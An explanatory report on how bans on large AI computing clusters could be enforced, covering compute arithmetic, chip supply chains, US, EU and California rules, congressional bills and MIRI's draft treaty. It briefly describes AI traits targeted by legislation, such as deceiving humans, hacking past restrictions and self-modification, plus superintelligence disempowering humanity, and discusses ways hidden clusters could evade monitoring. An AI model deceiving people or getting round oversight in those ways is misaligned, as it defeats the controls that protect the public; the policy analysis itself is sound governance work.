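# Illicit AI computing clusters: how large compute could be banned and still exist

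## What a large AI cluster is, and what it would mean to ban one

An AI cluster is a set of specialised chips networked so that they can work on one task. Developers use the largest clusters to train frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, and then to run them for customers. A cluster is illicit when its owner builds or uses it in breach of a law, an export control or a treaty. Several researchers and campaigners want rules that would ban large clusters or require inspections of them, because they think more capable systems could do catastrophic harm. Whether anyone could enforce such rules depends a good deal on how many chips a forbidden training run needs, how much electricity those chips draw, who makes them, and how easily an owner could hide them.

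Definitions differ on whether a cluster has to be in one place. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) includes any amount of compute (computing power, and the chips that supply it) that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) includes only systems on one contiguous campus. For the largest systems, the two definitions have mostly covered the same clusters, because developers have had strong reasons to put the chips together.

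### Why the chips sit together

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in a long series of small steps. At each step the chips process a batch of data, work out how every parameter should change, and apply the change before the next step begins. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory. Patel and Nishball (2024) estimate in *100,000 H100 Clusters* that training a model of GPT-4's size, 1.8 trillion parameters, needs up to 10.8 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100, the most widespread AI chip of 2024, has 80 gigabytes, so a single copy of the model takes up to about 135 chips.

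Engineers divide the work in three ways at once. In tensor parallelism, the chips inside one server (usually eight) share every layer of the model and exchange partial results several times per layer. In pipeline parallelism, different servers hold different layers and pass their output along. In data parallelism, separate groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model, process different data, and add up their proposed changes at the end of each step. Tensor parallelism needs by far the fastest links and data parallelism can use the slowest, so groups with full copies can sit in different buildings, while chips that share a layer cannot. Longer links also cost more. Patel and Nishball price optical links that reach 500 metres to 2 kilometres at up to 2.5 times as much as links that reach 50 metres, and links beyond 2 kilometres at more than ten times as much.

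Maintenance is another reason to keep the chips on one site. The chips work in step, so one fault can stop all of them. Patel and Nishball calculate that if each network link failed only once in five years on average, a new cluster of 100,000 chips would still have its first failure after about 26 minutes. Operators keep spare servers running and spare parts on site. A technician needs hours at best, and sometimes days, to repair a broken server. Chips on one campus can share the spares and technicians, along with a substation, backup generators and cooling plant.

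Power is a weaker reason to build on a single site than it seems. Sharing one power connection is convenient up to a point, but utilities struggle to deliver several gigawatts to one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes that companies prefer single campuses because they are simpler, but could connect distant sites if they had to. That possibility matters a great deal for any ban, and a later section discusses it.

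### The units, and one worked example

FLOP is the number of arithmetic operations in a whole training run, and FLOP/s is the number a chip or cluster can do each second. FLOP relates to FLOP/s as distance does to speed.

An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. That rate defines the H100-equivalent (H100e), a unit for adding up chips of different makes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* instead uses the H100's rate on 8-bit numbers, 1,979 trillion operations a second. This is double the 16-bit rate, so any chip that also doubles its speed at 8 bits gets the same count under either definition.

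No training run reaches the peak rate, because chips wait for data and for each other. Patel and Nishball report that laboratories achieved about 40% of it in 16-bit training of trillion-parameter models. For a cluster of 100,000 H100s:

- peak rate: 100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 = 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- rate at 40% utilisation: 3.96 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- time to reach 10^26 FLOP: 10^26 ÷ (3.96 × 10^19) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

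10^26 FLOP is nearly five times what Patel and Nishball estimate for GPT-4. The same run would take about 290 days on 10,000 H100s and eight years on 1,000. A limit on cluster size therefore slows a forbidden run, and makes it impossible only if the limit is low enough. A limit on FLOP alone lets an owner build as large a cluster as they can afford.

### Power, cooling and staff

An H100 draws 700 watts. The rest of its server adds about 575 watts per chip, and storage and network switches add roughly another tenth, so Patel and Nishball estimate that 100,000 chips need about 150 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies the 700 watts by 1.82 for the other equipment and by 1.14 for cooling and other losses in the building, which gives 1.45 kilowatts per chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a rounder figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100s, or 1 kilowatt each.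 A fair working range is 1 to 1.5 kilowatts per H100.

A power limit set in megawatts would be too high for newer chips, which do more computation per watt. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading systems' computation per watt grew by a factor of 1.34 each year from 2019 to 2025, so the same limit would allow more compute every year.

Almost all this electricity becomes heat, and the equipment that removes it stands on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes one of the largest sites, in Memphis, Tennessee, which by September 2025 had 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW. Its owner, SpaceXAI, later added large arrays of fan-driven condensers, more batteries, and more gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Land clearing had begun only in February 2025, and the first chips came online that October. Smaller sites show fewer outward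 signs, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

Few people work at a large AI cluster once it is running. eWeek relayed a projection that the site OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, would take 1,500 people to build and 100 to run. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported a guaranteed minimum of 57 jobs there, while one of the developers expected more than 100, including technicians, turbine operators and maintenance workers. These forecasts were for an early stage of the project, and the site has grown since. Still, they suggest that an enforcement plan relying on insiders to come forward might have only on the order of 100 potential informants among a site's operating staff, and many more among the people who built it.

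### How large the largest sites are

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its figures from the end of November 2026 show which five sites were largest. IT power is what the computing equipment alone can draw. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%.

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
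| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

New Carlisle draws more power than Abilene but has less compute, so power draw is only a rough guide to a site's compute. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives each of its power estimates an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It also notes that a site may split its chips among many jobs and users. If Colossus 2 put every chip on one run at 40% utilisation, it would pass 10^26 FLOP in about two days.

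Epoch AI calculates that the record for a single site was 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and has doubled roughly every seven months. It tracks 99 sites with a total of 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range from 30 to 79%. Most of the rest is uncatalogued rather than secret, but an authority that wanted a complete list would start with only about half of the world's AI compute.

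### Why chips look governable

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons for regulating AI through compute. Large clusters are detectable because they need so much power and equipment. Chips are excludable, because whoever holds one can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same computing time. Chips are also quantifiable, since regulators can count them and look up their speed. Finally, a handful of firms controls chip production. Algorithms and data mostly lack these properties. Anyone can easily copy them once they are out, and Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

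The supply chain is the most important of the four for a ban, because it can be controlled before a cluster exists. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the processors for the leading US-designed AI chips and also joins them to their memory, a step called advanced packaging. The memory comes from three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC's most advanced production depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three memory makers as effectively sold out and forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027. In such a market, a secret buyer could hardly buy parts for a few hundred thousand chips unnoticed.

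In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of this memory to China, and Epoch AI judges that the rule effectively closed off the Chinese market. But Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million units to Chinese customers that month, and Epoch AI finds a jump in unattributed purchases in the last quarter of 2024 that fits reports of stockpiling. Control over a few factories can restrict future supply, but it doesn't affect goods already delivered, and buyers who expect a rule have a reason to stock up before it takes effect.

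This supply chain is also not the only one. Huawei designs its own Ascend chips, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarises an estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. That is far behind the frontier, but it is still tens of thousands of H100-equivalents, well above the level at which several proposed rules would apply. A ban that relied on TSMC and its suppliers would need China's agreement to cover chips like these.

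### Four ways to be illicit

"Banning large clusters" can mean at least four things, and an enforcer would need different evidence for each. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements on AI, and the thresholds named in four of them show how widely the meanings differ.

A cluster may be illicit because it is unregistered. One draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, so an owner who failed to declare a few racks of chips would be in breach whatever the chips were used for. To detect this, the enforcer has to find the facility and check it against a list of registered clusters.

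A cluster may be banned because it is too large. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes a ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s, which is about 100,000 H100s at the 16-bit rate. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s. Every site in the table above exceeds both ceilings. Adopting either one today would mean shutting down or breaking up facilities that operate openly, and the evidence of a violation would be a count of chips.

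A third possibility is that the owner is not allowed to have those chips at all. The United States controls exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*). The same servers can be legal in one country and illegal in another. The offence is diversion, which means moving chips from a permitted buyer or place to a forbidden one. An inspector looking at the racks can learn little about diversion without the sales records.

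Finally, a registered cluster of permitted size with lawfully bought chips could be used for a forbidden task. The draft treaty with the 16-chip limit would also prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a total that a cluster of 100,000 H100s reaches in about seven hours. Proving such a breach requires some record or measurement from inside the facility of what the chips computed. Baker and colleagues stress that it is a large step from locating a data centre to determining its use.

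One cluster can of course fail on several counts. Smuggled chips will seldom appear in a register.

### Three tasks for whoever enforces the ban

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break the agreement must be under control. From this they derive three tasks for the enforcer: keeping declared chips to permitted uses, making sure that newly made chips go only to declared facilities, and finding the existing chips that nobody declared.

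For declared chips, Koopmanschap and Barten envisage inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and re-running declared work to see whether it gives the declared result. If doubt remains, the enforcer switches the facility off. They consider these measures sufficient. Baker and colleagues, who examined the technical methods in more detail, are more guarded. They expect that, until much more research is done, a determined state could get around the measures that rely on the chips or on devices attached to them. This disagreement is narrower than it seems, because Koopmanschap and Barten base their confidence on the enforcer's ability to switch the facility off. But that ability depends on access to the building, and they set aside the question of how countries such as the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

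Tracking new chips relies on the concentrated supply chain, and it too has a last resort, which is to halt production at the few critical plants. The search for hidden chips has no last resort. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to be the first task to fail as thresholds fall, and they find that existing proposals give it less attention than they give to controlling declared sites.

How long the search lasts also depends on how well tracking works. If tracking works, hidden clusters can only contain chips that existed when the agreement began, so the enforcer only needs to search once, at the start. But if chips keep leaking out of the tracked supply, the enforcer must keep searching for as long as the ban lasts.

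## Laws and bills that restrict large compute

The laws now in force in the United States and Europe do not ban large clusters. Most of them allow training runs above a compute threshold but require the developer to notify a regulator, publish a safety plan or report accidents. US export controls, covered in a later section, are the main exception because they bar some buyers from having the chips at all. Under the other laws, a cluster becomes illicit only if its owner fails to declare what they are doing with it. Bills before the US Congress go much further, and the most ambitious would make it a crime to possess some kinds of AI system. Under nearly all of these laws and bills, though, the authorities would rely mainly on developers to report their own activity.

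### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP and to share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also required anyone who acquired or held a computing cluster above 10^20 FLOP/s to report its existence, location and total computing power. This requirement applied only to machines in a single data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits a second.

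The hardware threshold was the same as the ceiling Aguirre proposes, about 100,000 H100s at the 16-bit rate. At the 8-bit rate, it was about 50,500 H100s (10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)).

The order measured a cluster by its theoretical maximum speed, so how well the owner ran the chips made no difference. But it did not specify a number format, so the owner of 70,000 H100s could have argued that the clause did not apply.

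The cluster reporting clause applied to hardly anyone in practice, because the largest single site had only just reached the reportable size in September 2024 and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The threshold for training runs was stricter, since a cluster a tenth of that size could pass 10^26 FLOP within a year. The government would have learned of such a run only if the developer reported it.

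The order gave cloud companies a part in enforcement by directing the Commerce Department to make them verify the identity of foreign customers. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) infers from this that the order's drafters expected cloud providers to identify and report relevant training. He concludes that the order showed such reporting to be workable, although nobody had tested how accurate or complete the reports would be if companies tried to evade the rule. That seems a little generous, since the Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 and had not finalized it when the order lapsed.

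### Europe and California

The EU AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this poses a systemic risk, and its provider must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 290 days while drawing only 1 to 1.5 megawatts. Colossus 2 would need about five hours if it worked on a single job.

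The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can also argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, and a panel of independent experts can alert it to models, so the system does not depend entirely on providers reporting themselves. But the experts can only flag models they know about. The Act applies to models placed on the EU market, so a company that trained a large model in secret and never offered it in Europe would mostly fall outside it.

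Ansari's main objection to the European threshold is that it is fixed, while the training compute of frontier models doubles about every six months. One group of researchers he cites recommends raising it tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, which would offset only about 20 months of growth at that rate. The Act lets the Commission update the figure but provides no formula for doing so.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, including later fine-tuning. Developers above the threshold with annual revenue over $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. All developers above the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Only the attorney general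 can bring a case, and the maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

SB 53 does not create a register of clusters or require developers to announce when they begin a training run. If a company published nothing, the attorney general would need other evidence that it had passed 10^26 FLOP. That evidence would most likely come from an insider, and the law protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. That definition fits a laboratory's safety staff much better than the data-centre technicians and turbine operators who would know about an undeclared building full of chips.

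### Access before release

An executive order of June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework under which the US government can examine leading models up to 30 days before their release. The order states that it is not intended to create a licence, but Lawfare argues in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that companies now need one anyway. On June 12 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

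These episodes support Lawfare's reading. The framework is hardly voluntary if a company that refuses can lose its product. But the government's leverage depends on the company wanting to sell something. A developer who trains a model for internal use, or a covert project with no customers, has no release for the government to delay, and the order would not help anyone find them.

### What outsiders could learn

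Ansari finds that the EU rules and the revoked US order also depend on self-reported compute, as does the United Kingdom, where a government institute tests models by agreement with their developers. None of the three has an independent technical way to check a reported figure or discover an unreported run. A developer might also stay below a threshold on paper, for example by splitting a run between facilities that report separately.

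Cloud companies are the most promising outside source of information. To bill customers, they already record which chips each one used and for how long, along with power draw and network traffic. Ansari describes classifiers, trained on records from a university computing centre, that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. The users in those records were not hiding their work, and researchers have not systematically tested the method on customers who do. Its accuracy also falls when a customer spreads a job over several providers, and a customer turned away by one provider can try another.

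Companies that own their chips, such as Meta and SpaceXAI, leave no such records with anyone else. Their electricity suppliers know how much power they use, but cannot tell from heavy use alone whether it is for AI training, climate simulation or financial modelling. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power-based detection would raise false alarms.

Self-declaration rules are much stronger against the companies that legislators had in mind than against a developer with nothing to sell. A laboratory that sells to the public and uses its clusters to help raise money would find it hard to deny having them, and a false report would put it at risk from its own staff and investors.

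### Bills that would go further

Several bills in the present Congress would strengthen government oversight of AI. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938) would bar companies from deploying an advanced AI system until they had complied with a testing programme run by the Energy Department, with fines of at least $1 million a day. CongressDocket, a site that summarises legislation, gives the bill's threshold as 10^26 operations. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to recommend a plan for a permanent framework to Congress. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the plan would have to include proposals for continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud inputs. Such monitoring would provide an outside check that existing law lacks, but the bill requires only a plan for it. The programme would also draw up options for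 government control of superintelligence, including nationalisation, according to the bill's text on congress.wiki.

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, would halt the construction and upgrading of large AI data centres until Congress passed laws on AI safety review, jobs, the environment and local consent, according to congress.wiki's summary of the bill. Members of the House introduced a companion bill in June. The Sanders bill is the strongest of the American laws and bills for detection, because a construction site is much easier to see than a training run, and the Energy Department would publish a quarterly report on every AI data centre, with powers to inspect and to subpoena records. However, the bill would not close any existing sites, so owners could keep using their clusters for any training they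 liked.

Other legislators still prefer to place duties on developers. According to a section-by-section summary from Rep. Obernolte's office, a House discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act defines frontier models, frontier developers and independent organisations to verify their work. It would also give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation a basis in law.

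### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House) on September 23, 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, temporarily pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to administer the ban and the pause.

Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government. The ban is broader than its title suggests because it covers systems that only match humans.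 Superintelligence generally means AI that goes beyond even a hypothetical system equal to human reasoning, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The ban also reaches systems that are not superintelligent. The bill lists six "precursor" characteristics, described as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys a system with even one of them would break the law. Use inside a company counts as deployment, so a laboratory could not avoid the ban by keeping a model to itself. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call between them describe traits that include the capacity to:

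- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get round restrictions in order to hack into computers
- help with the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

For other advanced systems, the pause would last until the new department had issued safety rules. After that, companies would submit their plans to the department before developing a system and get the department's approval before deploying it publicly. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the House version amounts to a permit system. The department's secretary would decide what counts as "advanced" and could adjust the threshold as the technology changed. Laboratories would have to give the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data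 centres.

The penalties are far heavier than those in existing AI laws. The worst offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the department could bar individual employees from the industry for ten years. According to Reason, criminal liability would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

Reason mainly objects that the bill would outlaw models already in use. It cites the sponsors' own press release, which described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI" and to circumvent restrictions in order to hack into computers. The bill lists both traits. Reason also cites METR, a nonprofit evaluator, which estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. Reason concedes that it is debatable whether a doubling counts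 as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

A defender could reply that automating "the process" of AI research means doing all of it without people, and that today's models do only part. This reply is weak because few companies would risk their employees' imprisonment on that reading when a reckless mistake is enough for a conviction. Some of the other traits are even easier to satisfy. Any model that can bluff at poker can deceive humans, at least on a literal reading. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he hopes the technology will produce medical breakthroughs. To match those intentions, the bill would need either a narrower list of traits or a measure of how strongly a system must show them.

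The bill has little chance of passing for now. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) wrote that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". Democrats won a majority in the November elections, and Wilkins reports growing interest in the bill among them, though moderates are still undecided. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Casar now talks of a "skinny bill" that would cover only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support it. Reason notes that the existing bill uses the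 term only once and does not define it. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and could veto either version.

If the bill passed, the department would have extensive access to every laboratory that applied for a permit. A developer who never applied would be as hard to find as under the existing laws, and the precursor rule would make the search harder because the offence depends on what a model can do. An inspector cannot tell from outside a building whether the model inside can deceive people or speed up research, because someone has to test it. The long prison terms could lead employees to report a forbidden project early, but they would also give people already implicated more reason to keep quiet.

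The ban on possession would also be hard to enforce, for reasons that *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives for dangerous models in general. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. The weights (trained parameters) of the largest openly available models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Once such a model exists, governments could hardly verify that every copy was gone. To enforce the ban, the department would therefore have to look for small clusters as well as large ones.

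Barnett concludes that restrictions have to begin before training. Governments would need to move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres and keep new chips from going anywhere else. Koopmanschap and Barten also propose this limit on new chips. No American or European law requires either measure, and neither does the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as its sponsors and the press describe it.

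## A draft treaty that forbids unregistered clusters

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, only one of which would require countries to gather their AI chips into monitored facilities. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted that proposal for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a research organisation that believes superintelligence built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe.

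The United States and China would lead the coalition and invite every other country to join. The two would form an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. A technical body under the council would keep the register of clusters, coordinate inspections and adjust the numbers in the treaty. Its director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. No government has adopted the draft. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist yet, and they describe their numbers as guesses.

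The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test a model for that, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. To prove a breach, an enforcer only needs to show how much compute the developer used. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require proof of what a model can do, which is much harder to establish.

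### Limits on training

The draft forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need permission. It would have to submit its code, data and a compute estimate before starting, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to visit the site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could halt the run if the model's abilities looked worrying. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. The technical body could also exempt some kinds of work, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

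The draft treaty sets a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which means further training of a finished model. Any model that existed before the treaty counts as finished. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and published the weights of many of them. Governments cannot recall those copies, but Scher and colleagues think the limit could stop people from improving the models much.

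These limits are far below current practice. Scher and colleagues set the main ban slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, notes that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025. If all of Colossus 2's chips were used for one training run at 40% utilisation, the run would reach the banned level in about half an hour.

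Unlike Executive Order 14110, the draft has a rule for number formats. An operation on 8-bit numbers counts in full towards the limits, so a developer could not halve its reported total by switching to a smaller format.

### Sixteen chips

The draft also regulates any cluster of chips with a capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers are at the limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if the owner networks them to work on the same job. The last condition is meant to cover owners who divide their chips between several addresses. A later section considers how well such definitions handle training spread over many small sites.

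An owner with exactly 16 H100s would need no monitoring. Using the same assumptions as the example in the first section:

- peak rate: 16 × 9.9 × 10^14 = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s
- rate at 40% utilisation: 6.34 × 10^15 FLOP/s
- time to reach 10^24 FLOP: 10^24 ÷ (6.34 × 10^15) ≈ 158 million seconds, or about five years

Scher and colleagues arrive at two years, because they assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. On either estimate, the largest unmonitored cluster is a poor tool for breaking the main ban. It's a much better tool for breaking the other limits:

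| Limit | 16 H100s, 16-bit at 40% | 16 H100s, 8-bit at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (permission needed) | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP (post-training banned) | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP (all training banned) | 5 years | 2 years |

Scher and colleagues concede that people could reach the lowest limit with undeclared chips. The post-training limit seems the more serious gap, since an owner could download an open model and exceed it within months on unmonitored hardware. Memory would be a partial obstacle, because sixteen H100s hold about 1.3 terabytes, roughly an eighth of what Patel and Nishball estimate is needed to train a model of GPT-4's size. The owner would have to use a smaller model or a slower method.

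### Is sixteen too low?

Koopmanschap and Barten compare MIRI's thresholds with those in three other proposals: Aguirre's, Miotti and colleagues', and a plan by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues for a global "pause button" on AI. The table converts limits on cluster speed into an equivalent number of H100s, using the chip's 16-bit rate.

| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training needs permission above (FLOP) | Clusters banned above | Clusters regulated above |
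|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | no limit | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | not specified | not specified | not specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |

The MIRI draft bans training above a compute threshold a thousand times lower than Aguirre's or Miotti's. Its threshold for regulating clusters is about 60 times lower than Aguirre's and six times lower than Miotti's. Because the cluster thresholds differ by less than the training thresholds, an unregulated cluster could reach the banned amount of compute soonest under the MIRI draft. The largest such cluster could do so in five years, compared with about 80 years under Aguirre's proposal and 800 under Miotti's.

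The obvious objection to the 16-chip threshold is that frontier models take far more chips to train, at least 10,000 by Barnett's estimate. MIRI compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The treaty would put such laboratories under international monitoring to stop projects hundreds or thousands of times larger. Baker and colleagues limited their study to the use of thousands of chips over several months, partly because rules on smaller amounts would intrude on ordinary computing. They suggest that a regime might even start at hundreds of thousands of chips.

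Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so the limits should err on the low side. They add that very few individuals own 16 H100s, and that the limit of 25 gigabits a second is faster than any household internet connection. They would consider lowering the chip limit to eight, but hesitate because smaller clusters are harder to find. They think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

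These reasons are good if 10^24 FLOP is the right place for the ban. A registration threshold of 100 H100s would let an unmonitored owner break the ban in under ten months, and a threshold of 1,000 would let them break it in a month. The case for 10^24 itself is weaker. Dozens of models had already passed it by mid-2025 and people run the open ones freely, so the ban would do nothing about the dangers of models like those. It is a safety margin against better algorithms, and the size it needs to be depends on whether governments can slow the algorithms down.

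### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the treaty would have to lower its cluster threshold at the same rate to keep the same protection. A threshold of sixteen H100s would fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after the second, and less than one chip after the third. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

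The training ban would lose its margin even sooner. If training efficiency triples each year, a run at 10^24 FLOP would match DeepSeek-V3 after one year, and the draft is already slightly more than a year old.

The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. The restricted research includes work on better training methods for general-purpose models, training across scattered sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to make those chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general AI abilities.

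To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that do similar research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Those groups are small enough to monitor, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and according to the draft's commentary, a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed. Inspectors might spot new methods in the approved training runs, because those runs may use only techniques on the list. Research is still probably the hardest part of the treaty to police, and the chip limits would not last long without controls on it.

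### Moving chips into declared sites

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster above the threshold, place it in a declared facility, and submit a register giving the location, type and number of chips, with serial numbers where possible. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and the technical body would have to approve each move. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, so an owner could not write chips off and repair them later.

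Owners would keep their property. A large data centre could stay where it is, with inspectors and monitoring equipment added. Owners of small clusters would often have to send their chips to a larger facility and use them over a network, much as cloud customers do. The technical body could require further consolidation if a country had more sites than inspectors could cover.

The draft's appendix contains a slower timetable. It aims to have clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents monitored on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. On this timetable, countries would miss the 120-day deadline for the smallest clusters.

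The timetable roughly follows how long a cluster would need to break the training ban. At 8 bits and 50% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would take 12 days and 100 would take 117. However, each deadline fits only the smallest clusters in its group. A hidden cluster of 900 H100s could finish a banned run in 13 days, but the searchers would have until day 100 to find it. This gap is less serious because one run at 10^24 FLOP would produce a model of a kind that already exists, and most of the world's AI chips are in large facilities that inspectors would reach early.

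### Checking what declared chips do

Once the chips are in a declared building, inspectors still have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work. The draft would let owners keep running existing models (inference). With the methods of 2025, inference needs far less traffic between chips than training does, so inspectors could require slow cables between the servers. The chips could still run models for users but could not train a large model efficiently. Low-communication training, covered in a later section, would weaken this method. If inspectors could not establish what a set of chips was being used for, the owner would have to switch it off.

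Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for large clusters. Each layer is a set of checks that, if fully developed, could reveal a violation on its own.

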